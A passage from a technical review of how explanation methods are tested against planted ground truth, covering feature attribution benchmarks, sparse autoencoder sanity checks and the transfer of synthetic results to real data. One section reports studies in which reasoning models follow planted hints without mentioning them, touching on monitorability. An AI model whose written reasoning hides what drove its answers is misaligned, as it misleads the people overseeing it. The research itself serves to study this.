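| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
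| One feature changes another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero matters | 0 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| OR | 0 | 3.29 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Every method passed the weighted-sum test. The next unit models a patient whose normal temperature would be reassuring if the patient had not just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the hand-built network, the drug feature switches off the neuron that responds to temperature, so the gradient is zero and gradient-based methods give no importance to either feature. The hand-built network exaggerates this weakness. On trained networks, the error of Integrated Gradients fell to 0.060, probably because those networks spread the conflict between the two features over many neurons.

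Some of the other errors come from the choice of ground truth. In the cancellation unit, the ground truth assigns the temperature its full effect and the drug an equal and opposite one. Exact Shapley values are half as large for both features, because in half of the feature orderings the drug comes first and there is nothing to cancel yet.

In the next unit, a client's salary might be weighted differently depending on whether the client is young or old. The benchmark's correct answer gives age a score of zero, even though age determines the weight of the salary. Shapley values give age some of the credit, which seems at least as reasonable, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

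The zero unit is meant to test whether an explanation gives a nonzero score to a feature that is important even though its value is 0, such as a heart rate of 0. But the ground truth is the change in output when the feature is set to 0, and setting a feature that is already 0 to 0 changes nothing. The unit therefore treats a score of zero as correct, and some of the methods with perfect results may be making the mistake it was meant to catch.

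Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, yet their errors on AND were 0.010 and 0.355. This gap agrees with the results on Boolean formulas and again suggests that the approximation causes the larger error.

The benchmark's greatest success was finding a software bug. In another unit, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they cannot affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT still gave them so much importance that its error was 62.9. The team traced the error to Captum, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong layer. Correcting that step reduced the error to zero. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test without hand-built models would probably have missed the bug.

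### Correlation in tables

XAI-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, includes a measure called faithfulness. It replaces each feature with its expected value given the others, records the change in the model's output, and correlates these changes with the explanation's scores for the features. When the label was a weighted sum of independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. As the correlation ρ between the features rose to 0.99, LIME's faithfulness dropped by as much as 90%.

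LIME's explanations may not have worsened as much as this suggests. In a linear model, replacing a feature with its expected value changes the output by the feature's coefficient times the gap between its actual and expected values. When features are independent, the expected value is the mean, so this change equals the feature's SHAP value. At ρ = 0.99 the features almost coincide, and the small remaining gaps have little to do with the features' values. Even exact SHAP values, calculated as if the features were independent, would then score much lower, because the measure no longer reflects how far each feature is from its mean.

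The table compares several measures at one level of correlation, ρ = 0.5, for a neural network trained on a nonlinear rule. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlation, MAPLE combines a local model with similar training records, and L2X learns to select the most informative features. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of adding noise to the input, so lower is better.

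| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Faithfulness | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.114 |

L2X's scores are unrelated to the exact Shapley values, yet it beats SHAPR on infidelity. On the simulated wine data, SHAPR had the highest correlation with the exact Shapley values of all the methods, at 0.945. But it scored only 0.549 on a test that removes the highest-ranked features and retrains the model, while random scores reached 0.698. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are correlated, because the new model can recover the missing information from the remaining features.

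The tree study by Ayad and colleagues shows that a method can look good on one kind of data by accident. The study used the datasets in which only the first feature determined the label, plus 12 XOR datasets in which both features did. LIME and a similar local-surrogate method gave the two features roughly equal importance on both kinds of dataset. This is correct for XOR and wrong for the others, so a benchmark that contained only XOR would have made both methods look reliable. The local-surrogate method was also the most stable of the six tested, which makes it another example of a method that can give stable but incorrect explanations.

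Ayad and colleagues recommend avoiding both methods when some features may be irrelevant. They also recommend avoiding Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in prediction along a tree's branches, when labels are noisy. They found that three versions of SHAP agreed closely with one another but were the furthest from the ground truth. This criticism is weaker than it sounds because, on the datasets where only the first feature mattered and no labels were flipped, the decision trees never used the second feature. The ground truth still gave that feature an importance equal to its correlation with the first, so an explanation that accurately described the tree was bound to score worse. The study also used only two features, so its results don't show what happens with more.

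### Adding columns

Alkhonini and Fkih found that correlation mattered more than the choice of method. This fits the original XAI-Bench results, where LIME lost up to 90% of its faithfulness as ρ rose, while SHAPR and LIME differed by only about a third at ρ = 0.5. Alkhonini and Fkih also report that MAPLE did better than the Shapley-based methods at high correlation, but they do not name the measure they used in their conference abstract. The measure matters because MAPLE was best on infidelity in the original study but well behind on exact Shapley values.

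They found a limit of ten features for exact methods, which have to go through every combination of features for each record. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

Adding features probably reduced LIME's accuracy the most because its explanations stop being local. With many features, all its altered copies are about equally far from the original record, so giving the closest ones more weight makes little difference. If we add independent, normally distributed noise to every feature, the distances vary by about 23% around their average with 10 features, but by only 7% with 100. LIME also has to estimate more coefficients, so the same number of copies gives less precise estimates.

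Any method whose scores contain random error would show some of this decline. Suppose a true feature has a score of 2, and each irrelevant feature has a random score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true feature outranks every irrelevant one 89% of the time when there are 5 of them, but only 11% of the time when there are 95. The noise in each score is the same in both cases, but more irrelevant features mean more chances for one to score above 2. A method that looks dependable in a ten-column benchmark may therefore rank the wrong feature first in a table with a hundred columns.

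## Explanations of language models

The methods in the earlier sections mostly score parts of the input. Researchers also explain language models by describing their internal activity as a combination of concepts, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or by using the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers have tested both approaches by planting part of the correct explanation in advance.

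### How a sparse autoencoder explains a model

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B). Individual numbers are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the popular superposition hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. In this section, a feature is one of these directions rather than a pixel or a column.

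An SAE tries to find the directions. Its encoder turns the activity x into a much longer list of strengths zⱼ, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up the matching directions dⱼ:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

A latent consists of a strength and its direction. Researchers read the texts that activate a latent most strongly, give it a label such as "legal terminology", and treat it as a concept that the model uses.

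Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so developers judge an SAE largely by how well it rebuilds the activity. The usual measure is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\text{average of }\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|x-\text{mean of }x\|^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activity. It is the counterpart of a classifier's accuracy. Anyone can measure it without a ground truth, and training directly improves it. Developers have also taken a high value as a sign that the latents are right, reasoning that a sum of only a few wrong directions could not match the activity well.

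### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that theory on synthetic activity. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents for each data point. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch, so some data points can have more than 20. JumpReLU keeps every latent above a learned threshold. Matryoshka also requires the first latents on its list to rebuild the activity without the rest.

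In the easier setting, every feature was active equally often. In the harder setting, the frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, because real features seem to vary widely in frequency. The table gives the share of true features that each design recovered.

| Design | Equal frequencies | Varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
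| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed still explained between 67% and 73% of the variance. When the frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK found about five times as many features as the others.

A rough calculation shows how wrong directions can explain so much of the variance. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. If we draw 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given data point has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with it, so it captures 0.37², or 14%, of the point's squared length. If we subtract that part, pick the closest direction to what remains, and do this 20 times with similar success, only 0.86²⁰, or 5%, remains. A dictionary of random directions could therefore explain about 95% of the variance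 if the encoder selected directions this well. An SAE's encoder selects less well because it picks all its latents at once, but explaining 67% of the variance is clearly possible without any true features.

Feature frequencies explain much of the result in the second setting. By my calculation from the published frequency range, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. An SAE that finds only those features captures about half of what it needs to reconstruct. It misses the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

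Crowding also means that even an SAE with every true direction would often activate the wrong latents. The overlaps between 20 active features create noise about half as strong as a typical active feature, enough to make roughly 50 inactive features look at least as active as a typical active one. This probably explains why TopK's better directions did not give it a better reconstruction.

### Random baselines on real models

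Korznikov and colleagues could not count recovered features on real models, so they compared trained SAEs with versions in which they kept part of the SAE close to its random starting values. If a benchmark measures whether an SAE has learned real features, these versions should do much worse on it.

The table gives results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing replaces, for example, the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

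| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label each latent and use the label to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE whose directions were kept near random, compared with 50% for guessing.

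The conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The baselines are also only partly random, because the rest of each SAE still learns. Even the directions "kept near random" only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. The test is more convincing with a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows such a direction to reach a similarity of only about 0.3. Under that limit, probing still scored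 0.64 and causal editing 0.68.

One failed baseline SAE casts doubt on the causal-editing results for the second model, Llama-3-8B. It explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 50%, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A tie on that test is therefore weak evidence about what either SAE has learned.

TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activity, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setup was simple. They may be right, but this comparison can't establish that, because TopK might have recovered many real features that the benchmarks didn't detect.

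### SynthSAEBench

The 3,200 features were independent of one another, whereas concepts in real text are related. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. It adds several properties that real features are likely to have:

- **Hierarchy.** Two thirds of the features form trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent exclude one another.
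- **Correlation.** A copula makes some features tend to be active together.
- **Uneven frequencies.** A few features are active very often and most are rare, as with words in a language.
- **Varying strength.** A feature can be strongly or weakly active, and a strongly active parent strengthens its children.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. To measure recovery, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a different true feature and average the cosine similarities. They also use the F₁ score to check whether each latent is active when its closest feature is.

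Several known problems with SAEs on language models reappeared. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents, while Matryoshka had the best latents but poor reconstruction. When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs missed fewer active features but wrongly detected more inactive ones. The SAEs also detected features less well than simple classifiers trained with the correct labels, with an F₁ of at most about 0.88 compared with 0.97. The comparison was unequal because SAEs are not given those labels, but it shows that the activity contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

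In a graded series of tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the same features to overlap more. As recovery became harder, explained variance fell for most SAE designs, but it rose for Matching Pursuit even though both measures of recovery fell. A developer who checked only the reconstruction would have thought that the Matching Pursuit SAE was improving.

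The calculation for random directions suggests why. If we pick 25 of 4,096 random directions one at a time, they can explain roughly a fifth of the variance in 1,536 dimensions but about three quarters in 256. When features are packed into fewer dimensions, an SAE that picks directions this way can therefore explain more of the variance without finding the true features. Stronger correlation between features had a similar but smaller effect, raising explained variance for most designs while slightly lowering F₁.

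The ranking of designs is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK, while Korznikov and colleagues found it slightly worse. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different training procedures. For instance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed Matryoshka's training to revive latents that were never active. The results may therefore depend on the training as much as on the design.

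Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a best case because its features really are linear directions, as SAEs assume. They argue that an SAE that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a real model. But the benchmark may be harder than a real model in at least one respect, which is how much its features overlap. They estimate that its features overlap as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and nobody knows whether such a model has that many.

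### Do the standard benchmarks track recovery?

Developers use SAEBench, a suite of indirect tests, to compare SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether these tests give higher scores to SAEs that recover more of the true features. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs, each with seven different numbers of active latents. He added three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect SAE called the oracle, which contained the 4,096 most frequent true features and always activated the right ones.

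Three of the tests can run on synthetic activity. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for detecting one concept and checks whether related concepts remain detectable. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one that recognises doctors partly by gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

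The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and the similarity of the latents to the true features, for the 35 trained SAEs. A good test should have a correlation close to 1.

| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
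| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but even fair SAEs score close to the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. The test can identify a bad SAE but can hardly distinguish a fair one from a good one.

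TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents was unrelated to the similarity of the latents, and its correlation with F₁ was −0.69. SCR at the same setting ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although it looks acceptable in the table. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. A likely reason is that the oracle stores each feature in a single latent, so removing ten latents to erase one or two features also destroys information that the classifier needs. A worse SAE loses less because it spreads each feature over many latents.

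Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model. This is weaker evidence, because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation computed on five items varies widely by chance.

The damaged SAEs showed a weakness in the better tests. To make one of these SAEs, Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so each latent responded to the same texts as before but pointed in another latent's direction. On a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B, this left the sparse-probing score at 0.86 and the score for automatic labels at 0.79. Both scores depend only on when a latent is active, so they cannot detect that its direction is wrong. Anyone who strengthened a latent to change the model's behaviour would then strengthen a different concept. TPP, SCR and causal editing all detected the damage, so dropping TPP and SCR, as Chanin recommends,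 makes it more important to keep a test that uses the directions.

Results on real activity support his doubts about TPP and SCR. As SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained, both scores fell when the tests removed 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also compared four closely related Matryoshka SAEs, training each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 scores could reliably tell the four apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This matters because most proposed improvements are small, and a developer who runs a noisy benchmark once may pick the winner largely by luck. (The earlier tests of neuron descriptions by Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found that most of the scores they examined could miss obvious damage.)

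### Raising distribution shift from 0 to 1

Developers train an SAE on one collection of text, but the model may later process something quite different. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in graded steps in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They trained a small two-layer network and an SAE on its internal activity, then gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution, from no shift at 0 to the largest at 1, while keeping the total variance constant.

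They measured what they call the faithfulness gap. They take the few directions in which the network's activity is strongest, do the same for the SAE's decoder, and calculate the distance between the two sets:

$$\text{gap}=\|\Pi_{\text{active}}-\Pi_{\text{SAE}}\|_F$$

Each Π is a matrix that projects activity onto the space spanned by one of the sets, and the subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. With r directions in each set, the gap ranges from 0, when the sets span the same space, to √(2r), when the two spaces are orthogonal.

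The gap grew steadily as the shift increased, because the SAE stayed the same while the network's activity moved to other directions. The reconstruction error grew too, so a user who kept measuring it would have had a warning.

Despite its name, the gap does not measure faithfulness in the usual sense. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, Lim and colleagues reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 by rotating the directions of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input. But removing the transcoder's most important latents then changed the model's output less than before, and the comprehensiveness score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Adjusting the directions to fit the new activity, without the rotation, left a gap of 5.88 but raised the score to 0.85. Doing both gave the best score, 0.96.

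For real language models, Lim and colleagues compared only shifted and unshifted text, with no steps in between. The SAE results are hard to reconcile with those from the small network. On GPT-2 Small, the gap was already 9.76 out of a maximum of 11.31 on ordinary text, and it rose to about 11 on financial filings. Two random sets of 64 directions in the model's 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8. The SAE's main directions were therefore far from the model's before any shift, and no closer than random ones after it. Transcoders followed the expected pattern better, with the gap rising from 5.89 to 9.79.

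### Planted hints in written reasoning

A model's written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Because nobody can list all the true causes of an answer, testers introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

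Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two leading reasoning models of early 2025, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average for Claude and 39% for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The rate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1, in relative terms, than on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

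That comparison has only two levels of difficulty, and the two sets of questions also differ in subject and style. A model that is unsure of its answer may switch by chance rather than because of the hint, in which case there is no influence to mention in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by counting how often models switched to answers that the hint did not suggest, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

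Later work complicates the idea of a single faithfulness rate for each model. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can follow what the model is doing from its reasoning. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out other important factors, and monitorability differs sharply between model families. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the reasoning that open-weight models write before answering diverges from their answers. A hint may appear in only one of these, so a tester has to specify which text counts as the explanation.

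A hint test shows even less about how a model reasons without hints. It checks for one cause that the tester already knows, so a model that mentions the hint could still give a false account of everything else. The rate at which models mention hints may also be a poor guide to how accurate their explanations are on other tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to get through a long calculation, and those steps are then more likely to reflect how it reached the answer.

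Testers can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after testers insert a serious mistake into a step, the model probably did not rely on that step.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks, without using hints or edits. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", giving a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pair suggests that something else, such as a preference for "yes", determined both answers. The study found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.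 Unlike a planted hint, however, a contradiction does not identify the real cause of the answers, and a model biased towards calling A larger in both cases would not contradict itself.

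## Whether synthetic results carry over to real data

A bank that explains its loan refusals with SHAP may learn that SHAP failed on a synthetic table. How much the bank should worry depends on what the test can show about SHAP's reliability on the bank's own data.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Synthetic tests can most easily show that a method can fail, because one counterexample is enough as long as the designer knows the correct explanation. Even an unrealistic, hand-built network with a few neurons can therefore disprove the claim that a method is always faithful.

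To show that a particular property causes the failure, researchers need datasets that differ only in that property. The smoothed Tetris images do not meet this standard because Clark and colleagues changed the signal strength along with the noise in most tasks.

To claim that a failure is common in practice, we also need to know how often real data have the property. Suppose a test measures how often a method ranks an irrelevant feature first, at four levels of correlation between that feature and the relevant one. We apply the result to two hypothetical collections of real datasets. Collection A is mostly surveys with unrelated questions, and collection B is mostly readings from sensors that measure nearly the same thing.

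| Correlation | Failure rate in the test | Share of collection A | Share of collection B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 2% | 70% | 10% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| Above 0.8 | 70% | 2% | 40% |

With F(d) for the failure rate at difficulty level d and p(d) for the share of datasets at that level, the overall failure rate is

$$\text{overall failure rate}=\sum_d p(d)\,F(d)$$

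This gives 7% for collection A and 39% for collection B, although the method and its difficulty curve are the same for both. If we knew nothing about the real datasets, we could say only that the rate is between 2% and 70%. Partial knowledge narrows the range. For example, if at most a tenth of the datasets have a correlation above 0.8, the rate cannot exceed 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%.

Researchers rarely measure such distributions. Caraker and colleagues took a step toward doing so by surveying public datasets and counting how many showed unstable rankings. But public datasets are not a random sample of the data that banks and hospitals use.

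Finally, a method that passes a test may still fail on other data. If a method makes no errors on 100 independently generated datasets, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This bound applies only to data from the same generator. In the example, a method tested only at correlations below 0.3 would seem to fail 2% of the time but would fail 39% of the time in collection B. *Explainable AI needs formalization* likewise describes ground-truth benchmarks as only partial validation, since they cannot cover every real setting.

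### Do rankings of methods carry over?

The most direct test of transfer is to rank the same methods on synthetic and real data. *AGOP-IxG* does this for five attribution methods, including the new method it is named after, which filters out directions in which the model's output rarely changes much. On synthetic data, the paper compares each explanation with the planted importances. On real data, it replaces the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls.

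The new method had the best rank correlation with the planted importances on all three synthetic datasets. On real data, it came last for census incomes and third for credit-card defaults. From the published scores, we can calculate how well the synthetic rankings of the five methods predict the real ones:

| Synthetic dataset | Rank correlation with census data | Rank correlation with credit data |
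|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sparse nonlinear | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Interactions | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The results on the two real datasets also conflict with each other, with a correlation of −0.5. With only five methods, all of these values could be due to chance.

The real-data test could hardly separate the methods. The retrained models' accuracy, averaged over the feature-removal steps, differed between methods by at most 1.3 percentage points on the census data and 1.8 on the credit data. The original credit model was 77.4% accurate, slightly worse than always predicting that the client will not default.

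The synthetic test may also have favoured the new method. The test took its correct scores from the formula that generated the labels instead of from the network. But the network fitted every training label, including those that noise had changed, so it may have used some features that were irrelevant to the formula. A method that filters out those features would then score well while describing the network less accurately.

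Changing the measure can reverse a result even on the same data. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) scored explanations on eight synthetic datasets in two ways. Explanations for class 1 scored better in seven datasets when compared with the ground truth, but explanations for class 0 scored better in six when tested by altering the input. The correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. So if a test that alters the input contradicts a synthetic ranking on real data, we cannot tell whether the ranking failed to carry over or the test is at fault.

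Ayad and colleagues avoided this problem for stability, which they measured the same way on synthetic and real data. The local-surrogate method was the most stable on their synthetic datasets but not on any of the four real ones, and it was the least stable on the cervical cancer data. The synthetic datasets had two features and the real ones had 11 to 35, so this is good evidence against applying a ranking from two-feature data to datasets with more features.

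*Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and Ritter, 2021) compared heatmaps for synthetic lesions placed on computer-generated noise and on slices of brain scans. The heatmaps varied strongly between the two backgrounds and between methods.

One synthetic result that carried over to real data is the weakness of Average Drop, a common score for heatmaps that measures how much the model's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of an image are kept. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* found that, of all the scores tested, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with explanation quality on two synthetic datasets. The paper then tried a meaningless heatmap on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, giving every pixel an importance of 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. This heatmap scored about as well as real explanations on Average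 Drop. It scored poorly, as it should, on ROAD, which compares the effects of removing the most and least important pixels and had done better than Average Drop on the synthetic data.

This weakness carried over because it comes from the formula. Showing more of an image rarely lowers the model's confidence, whether the image is synthetic or real. Results that depend on the correlations or backgrounds in one dataset will probably transfer less well.

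### Imitating a real dataset

Designers can narrow the gap between synthetic and real data by imitating the dataset they care about. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) started with records of 7.6 million European flights and their take-off delays. They grouped similar flights into six clusters, picked 300 records from each and made 100 copies of every record, for a total of 180,000 synthetic flights. In each copy, they added noise to the continuous features, left categories such as airport codes unchanged, and drew the delay at random from the cluster's range.

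To check how closely the imitation data matched the original, they compared the distribution of each continuous feature. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the imitation data that Liu and colleagues made for XAI-Bench. But two tables can match on every feature and still have completely different correlations between features, and these correlations often cause explanation errors. The altered copies probably preserve most correlations because each starts from a real flight, but comparing features one at a time cannot confirm this.

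A bigger problem is that the generator contains no rule linking particular features to the delay. Since delays are random within a cluster, the features can only help a model predict which cluster a flight belongs to. Islam and colleagues therefore took their reference explanation from the model. They multiplied each feature's value xⱼ by its overall importance ωⱼ in an XGBoost model, then rescaled the results to add up to the predicted delay ŷ:

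$$\text{reference score}_j=\hat y\,\frac{x_j\,\omega_j}{\sum_k x_k\,\omega_k}$$

This formula gives no importance to any feature whose value is zero. Because XGBoost's importances are never negative, the formula also gives the same sign to all features with positive values. If one such feature lengthens the delay and another shortens it, a faithful explanation would differ from the reference.

SHAP's rankings matched the reference slightly better than LIME's (0.852 versus 0.844, where 1 is a perfect match). The difference is small and the reference is doubtful, so this is weak evidence that SHAP would explain real flight delays better.

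### Switching a correlation on and off

Realistic data can also support a controlled comparison. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) used computer graphics to place 82 kinds of German traffic sign in road scenes. The graphics program came from *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), which gave the signs realistic dirt, wear and lighting and compared the results with a benchmark of real photographs.

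In three of the six new datasets, the background matched the sign. For example, wildlife warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children appeared in towns. In the other three, the background was random. Within each group, the datasets differed only in how much the camera angle varied.

The team trained three types of network on each dataset and explained their predictions on the same test images. The table gives the average share of positive importance that fell on the sign when Kernel SHAP was applied to the networks trained on frontal views.

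| Network | Trained on random backgrounds | Trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 73.1% |

All the networks had over 99% accuracy. Across all camera settings, matching backgrounds reduced the sign's share in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. The published confidence intervals cover variation between images but not between training runs, and each comparison used only one network per dataset. Still, if the backgrounds had no effect, at least eight of nine comparisons would go in the expected direction only about 2% of the time. With Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, the sign's share fell in seven of nine comparisons.

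The backgrounds had little effect on the predictions either. When ConvNeXt-Small was trained on frontal views with matching backgrounds, it misclassified 0.11% of the test images with matching backgrounds and 0.20% of those with random ones. But the version trained on random backgrounds also did worse on random ones, at 0.17% compared with 0.12%. Learned background associations therefore explain only about 0.04 percentage points of the increase, or 20 of the 49,200 test images. A faithful explanation should change only slightly here, as Kernel SHAP's did.

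However, an auditor with only one network could not have detected the correlation from its heatmaps. Even with random backgrounds, a quarter to a third of the importance fell outside the sign, so importance on the background need not come from a shortcut. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the sign's share rose by 3 to 8 points, a larger change than the background correlation had caused. They suggest that a network trained on several shapes has to compare a sign's outline with the background. The single-shape networks also had only 25 kinds of sign to distinguish, so shape may not fully explain the rise.

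### When real data change

Real data change over time, so researchers can look for hidden failures without generating data. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a fraud detector that flags a transaction if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. He applied the detector, without retraining it, to four later periods of 59,054 transactions each.

Between the first and last periods, the detector's F₁ score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Ozechi measured the fidelity of the explanations by replacing the five most important features with typical values. This changed the detector's output by an average of 3.5% in the first period and 3.2% in the last, a relative decline of 9%. Monitoring detection would therefore have revealed the failure, since the F₁ score fell much more than fidelity did. Ozechi acknowledges this but still recommends monitoring fidelity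 separately.

A stability check might have missed the decline, because feature rankings in neighbouring periods had correlations above 0.8. Explanations also became outdated when the detector was replaced. The features marked as most important in the old detector's explanations had only 72 to 77% as much effect on retrained detectors as those in new explanations. These results come from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

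In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict California house prices, using data from the middle 80% of the income range. He explained it with a surrogate, a linear model fitted to the network's predictions. Fidelity is the share of the variance in those predictions that the surrogate reproduces. Errors are root mean squared errors against the real prices.

| Income range | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
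|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

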